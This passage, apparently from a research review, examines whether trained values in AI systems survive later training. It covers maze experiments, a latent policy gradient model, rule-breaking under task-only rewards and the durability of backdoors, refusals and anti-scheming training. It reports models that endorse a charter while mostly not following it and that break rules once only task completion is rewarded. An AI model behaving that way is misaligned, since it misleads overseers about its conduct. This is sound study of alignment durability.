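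That is a good reason to expect flawed values to go uncorrected, but not to expect sound ones to decay. If anything, it suggests that a model keeps its values, good or bad, until some reward favours others.

The argument also concerns general skills, such as careful reasoning, which nearly every task uses. Hardly any task uses multiplication in base 7, which Sheikh's models quickly lost. On this view, a narrow skill that later training never uses can be lost for the same reason as a neglected value.

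### Are values simpler to learn?

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that a reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, and infers that judging answers is easier than producing them. He compares this to checking a proof, which is easier than finding one, and to young children, who know what they want long before they can get it. He adds that models have plenty of text to learn values from, because people love discussing them. And an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad to be safe, but it has no similar fallback when it is unsure how to achieve something.

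Most of this concerns the ability to recognise what people value, which counts as a skill here. Soares had already said that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence about an AI's goals. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts. Baines and colleagues' trading clerks, for example, kept endorsing their charter in conversation after they had mostly stopped following it.

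If, as Millidge argues, pretraining gives a model a good understanding of human values, later training doesn't have to rebuild that understanding to restore good behaviour. This could help explain why Zhang and colleagues could repair refusals with a single example. The same understanding would also make bad behaviour easy to bring out, because a model that can recognise good conduct can also recognise and imitate bad conduct.

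*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. Soares imagines a system that learns by itself and discovers options nobody trained it on. Someone who imagines developers checking and retraining the system at every step will be less worried. The review also notes that software can check formal proofs, chess games and answers to particular programming problems, but there is no comparable check for moral philosophy. This gives developers a practical reason to reward skills far more often than values, regardless of which is simpler.

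### Old goals in a maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how goals survive further training in a setting small enough to vary systematically. They trained agents to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze. Each agent saw the maze as an image, gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, so there were twelve possible goals.

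They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then trained copies of each agent on one of eight second goals, all red or black, for another three million steps, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. To test which objects an agent had learned to pursue, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 attempts per pair.

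The agents had never faced such a choice, yet their preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although nothing in the second stage rewarded either. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

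When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the old preference for that feature and limited the growth of a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red than before, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new goal by its color, so learning the shape would have earned it little extra reward.

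Soares's conditions hold here on a small scale. Both stages rewarded skill at navigating a maze, and the second stage did nothing to maintain the first goal. That goal survived anyway, so a value doesn't necessarily disappear when later training fails to maintain it.

### Why the new reward can leave the old preference alone

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. Instead of tracking the network's 4.8 million weights, it tracks ten numbers, w, that stand for what the agent wants. The value of an object is

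v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. S is a table, fitted to the data, that captures how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the chance that the agent goes to it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target, 1/τ, where τ reflects how far the agents fall short of perfect play. If training runs until it gets there, the new w is

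w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The bracketed term is the shortfall in value, adjusted for scale. The rest is a direction that depends only on the current goal's features, so the update makes the smallest change to w that satisfies the new reward.

Suppose there are two features, diamond and cross, with no confusion between them and a target of 2. The agent starts at (0, 0), and training on a diamond takes it to (2, 0). When it is then trained on a cross, it is 2 short of the target and can make up the difference only along the cross direction, so it ends at (2, 2). This satisfies the new reward and leaves the preference for diamonds unchanged. In a maze with both objects, the agent would go to the diamond 47 per cent of the time, the cross 47 per cent, and neither 6 per cent.

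Adding red to the example reproduces the other results. The target is still 2, but it is now the total value of an object with two features.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first stage, a red cross is worth 1 because it is red. That is 1 point below its target, and the update splits the missing point equally between red and cross. Red gets stronger, diamond doesn't change, and cross gains half of what it would have gained without the earlier training.

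The outcome changes if the old goal is present during the second stage. Suppose the agent at (2, 0) is trained to reach a cross in mazes that also contain a diamond. It now misses the reward when it goes to the diamond, so each update lowers the diamond's value as it raises the cross's. By the time the agent reaches the cross 88 per cent of the time, the success rate that a value of 2 gave it when the cross was alone, the diamond's value has fallen from 2 to about 0.07. The agent would then choose the diamond in about 6 per cent of mazes instead of 47 per cent. Both versions reward the agent for reaching a cross, but the old preference reduces its reward only in this one.

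An old preference can also erode when the old goal is absent, if the agent confuses the old goal's features with the new one's. In the fitted model, training that raises the value of crosses by 2 lowers the value of rings by about 0.3. Neutral training can therefore somewhat weaken an old preference by accident, which is the kind of drift Soares's argument depends on.

The model predicts the agents' choices well but not perfectly. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that left out everything before the final stage had an error of 0.204, which confirms that earlier goals matter. A version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as good as the full model, so these agents behaved roughly as if they had learned both goals at once. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used the same kind of small network for all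 of them. They did not test whether the old goals would survive a third or a tenth stage.

What language models learn from later training also depends, at least to some extent, on their earlier training. Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for liking the same cheeses. One model's documents cited affordability, and the other's cited support for America. Anthropic then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences, and each generalised in line with the reasons it had read.

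### Restraint under a task-only reward

In the mazes, the second stage usually gave the agent no reason to abandon its first goal. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a case where later training does give the agent a reason. The agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule. It first learns in a human environment, where some situations never reward completing the task. It then moves to a "sandbox" that rewards only completing the task.

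Their simplest learner keeps a count of what each situation has rewarded. Suppose it has met a situation n_H times with humans, who always rewarded restraint, and n times in the sandbox. If it had no initial leaning either way, the chance that it breaks the rule is

(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

After 100 lessons in restraint, the learner breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time, and it takes another 100 lessons in the sandbox to raise that to half. But if one decision is checked at each encounter, the first violation is more likely than not to come within 12 encounters. After 1,000 lessons in restraint, a violation is likely within 37 encounters, although reversing the overall habit takes 1,000. Whether a developer calls the value fragile or durable therefore depends on whether they count it as lost at the first violation or only once most choices have changed.

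A learner with limited memory loses this protection. If it moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment just rewarded after each encounter, seven encounters in the sandbox will reverse its habit, no matter how many lessons in restraint came before.

Brennan and colleagues tried the same thing with small neural networks, which took in two numbers describing what was at stake and output the probability of completing the task. The networks spent 20,000 rounds in the human environment and 3,000 in the sandbox. Some learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and others learned by RL to repeat their own rewarded actions. Each update used everything the network had seen if there was full replay, and only the latest round if there was no replay.

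The table shows the share of choices that broke the rule in situations where humans never reward breaking it. The last column comes from a separate test, run before the sandbox, in which the task was worth twice as much as in any situation the network had encountered.

| How the network learned | Replay | After the sandbox (%) | Unfamiliar stakes, before the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reward | Full | 12 | 9 |
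| Predicting the reward | None | over 99 | 8 |
| RL | Full | 0.01 or less | 69 |
| RL | None | 100 | 83 |

Whether restraint lasted depended on replay and little on learning rate. At all four learning rates tested, the prediction networks without replay were breaking the rule more than 99 per cent of the time within five sandbox encounters per situation.

The 12 per cent in the first row arose because the network had learned to match the share of stored rounds that came from the sandbox, which by the end was 3,000 of 23,000, or 13 per cent. Replay stopped the reward from being task-only, since most of each update still came from the human environment, but it didn't make the value resistant to a task-only reward. The RL network with replay learned to take whichever action had been rewarded more often in its stored rounds, so it would presumably have switched once the sandbox rounds outnumbered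 the human ones.

The last column is relevant to Soares's argument. The RL network with full replay kept its restraint almost perfectly through the sandbox, but it broke the rule 69 per cent of the time when the stakes were unfamiliar. A value can survive further training and still fail in a new situation, so the two questions need separate evidence.

Bad habits lasted in the same way. When the sandbox came first, the prediction network with full replay was still breaking the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 rounds with humans. Without replay, the rate fell below 10 per cent in about 30 rounds. Brennan and colleagues haven't tested any of this on language models, though they propose an experiment to do so. Their networks also had no separate skill to lose.

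### What the account predicts

A small extension of the forgetful learner shows what these ideas imply for mixed training data. Let p be the share of later examples that reward keeping a value and q the share that reward breaking it. The rest are neutral and have no effect. If f is the chance that the model breaks the value, and each relevant example moves f a fraction λ of the way towards what it rewards, the average change per example is

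λ · [q(1 − f) − p·f]

If p and q are both zero, f stays the same and the value survives. If q is above zero and p is zero, f rises until the value is gone. If both are above zero, f settles at q / (p + q) wherever it started, so what the model learned earlier affects only how long f takes to get there.

Neutral examples don't dilute opposing ones in this formula, which may be why so few opposing examples were enough to change the trading clerks' behaviour. If each opposing example moved the model 1 per cent of the remaining way, 164 of them would raise the rate of violations from 10 to 83 per cent, whether they came alone or among 8,000 neutral ones. The 1 per cent is invented, so the closeness to the clerks' actual 87 per cent is little evidence for the formula. A better test is the run in which a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and a tenth favoured profit. For that mixture, the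 formula predicts that models with opposite starting values will end up in the same place, and the training did remove most of the effect of the earlier documents.

Several other results fit this explanation. Tice and colleagues' models hardly changed during later training on quizzes and code. Compassion for animals survived supervised training on code but weakened after training on general helpfulness data, which may have worked against it. The effects of Schoen and colleagues' anti-scheming training weakened only slightly during RL for other skills. Alssum and colleagues prevented nearly all the loss of refusals during maths training by replaying a few safety examples.

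The account also explains why skills might seem to last longer than values, without assuming that they are sturdier. Developers reward mathematics, coding and clear writing at almost every stage, so p is high for those skills and q is close to zero. They may reward honesty a few times in one stage, then use a scoring system in the next that gives higher scores to confident answers. If developers rewarded honesty constantly and neglected mathematics, honesty should last longer than mathematical skill.

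### Where the predictions fail

Training that neither rewards nor penalizes a trait often weakens it more than this explanation predicts. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors from Zhan and colleagues' software agents without showing them the trigger. RL on code halved one model's compassion for animals. Khursheed and colleagues' models lost some of their preference for America even when RL rewarded them for following the constitution that contained it. The loss of base-7 multiplication poses the same problem for a skill, since training on everyday instructions doesn't reward wrong arithmetic.

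Brown and Young's model can explain some of these cases, because it allows training on one feature to lower the value of another. But the maze agents had only ten features. A language model has a vast number that might interfere with one another, and nobody has a table like S for features such as honesty, compassion and Python.

The trading clerk results are also hard to reconcile with the maze results. RL on cases where the charter and the lowest price agreed left a model that already followed the charter with a much smaller lead over the control than supervised fine-tuning did. Such a model was already earning its reward, so its old value should have blocked it from learning a new one based on price. Price may be the more noticeable feature, as crosses were in the mazes, where they shaped preferences more than any other feature did. It may also matter that the clerks had only read about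 the charter, while the maze agents had practised pursuing their first goal.

Counting rewards doesn't easily explain the speed of some recoveries either. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent. By the formula, each example moved the model about 3 per cent of the remaining distance to full compliance. Ten steps of the same size in the other direction would lower the rate only to about 70 per cent, but training on a single refusal ten times cut it to zero. To get even below 1 per cent, each repeat would have to move the model more than a third of the remaining distance. The repair makes better sense if the earlier refusals were still in the weights, but the reward account can't distinguish a suppressed value from a lost one, because its formula represents both as a high f.

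Rewarding a value in one setting may not protect it in another. Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding their models for following the constitution on ordinary requests, but this slowed and did not stop the rise in harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. The prediction holds only if the ordinary requests were too different to count towards p. That may well be right, but the account is hard to refute if researchers decide which examples count after seeing the result.

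Researchers could measure beforehand whether an update on the new data would strengthen or weaken the old behaviour. Zhan and colleagues did this for backdoors by comparing gradients, though the comparison predicted survival only loosely. The same calculation would work for honesty and for multiplication in base 7, using the same model and later training data for both.
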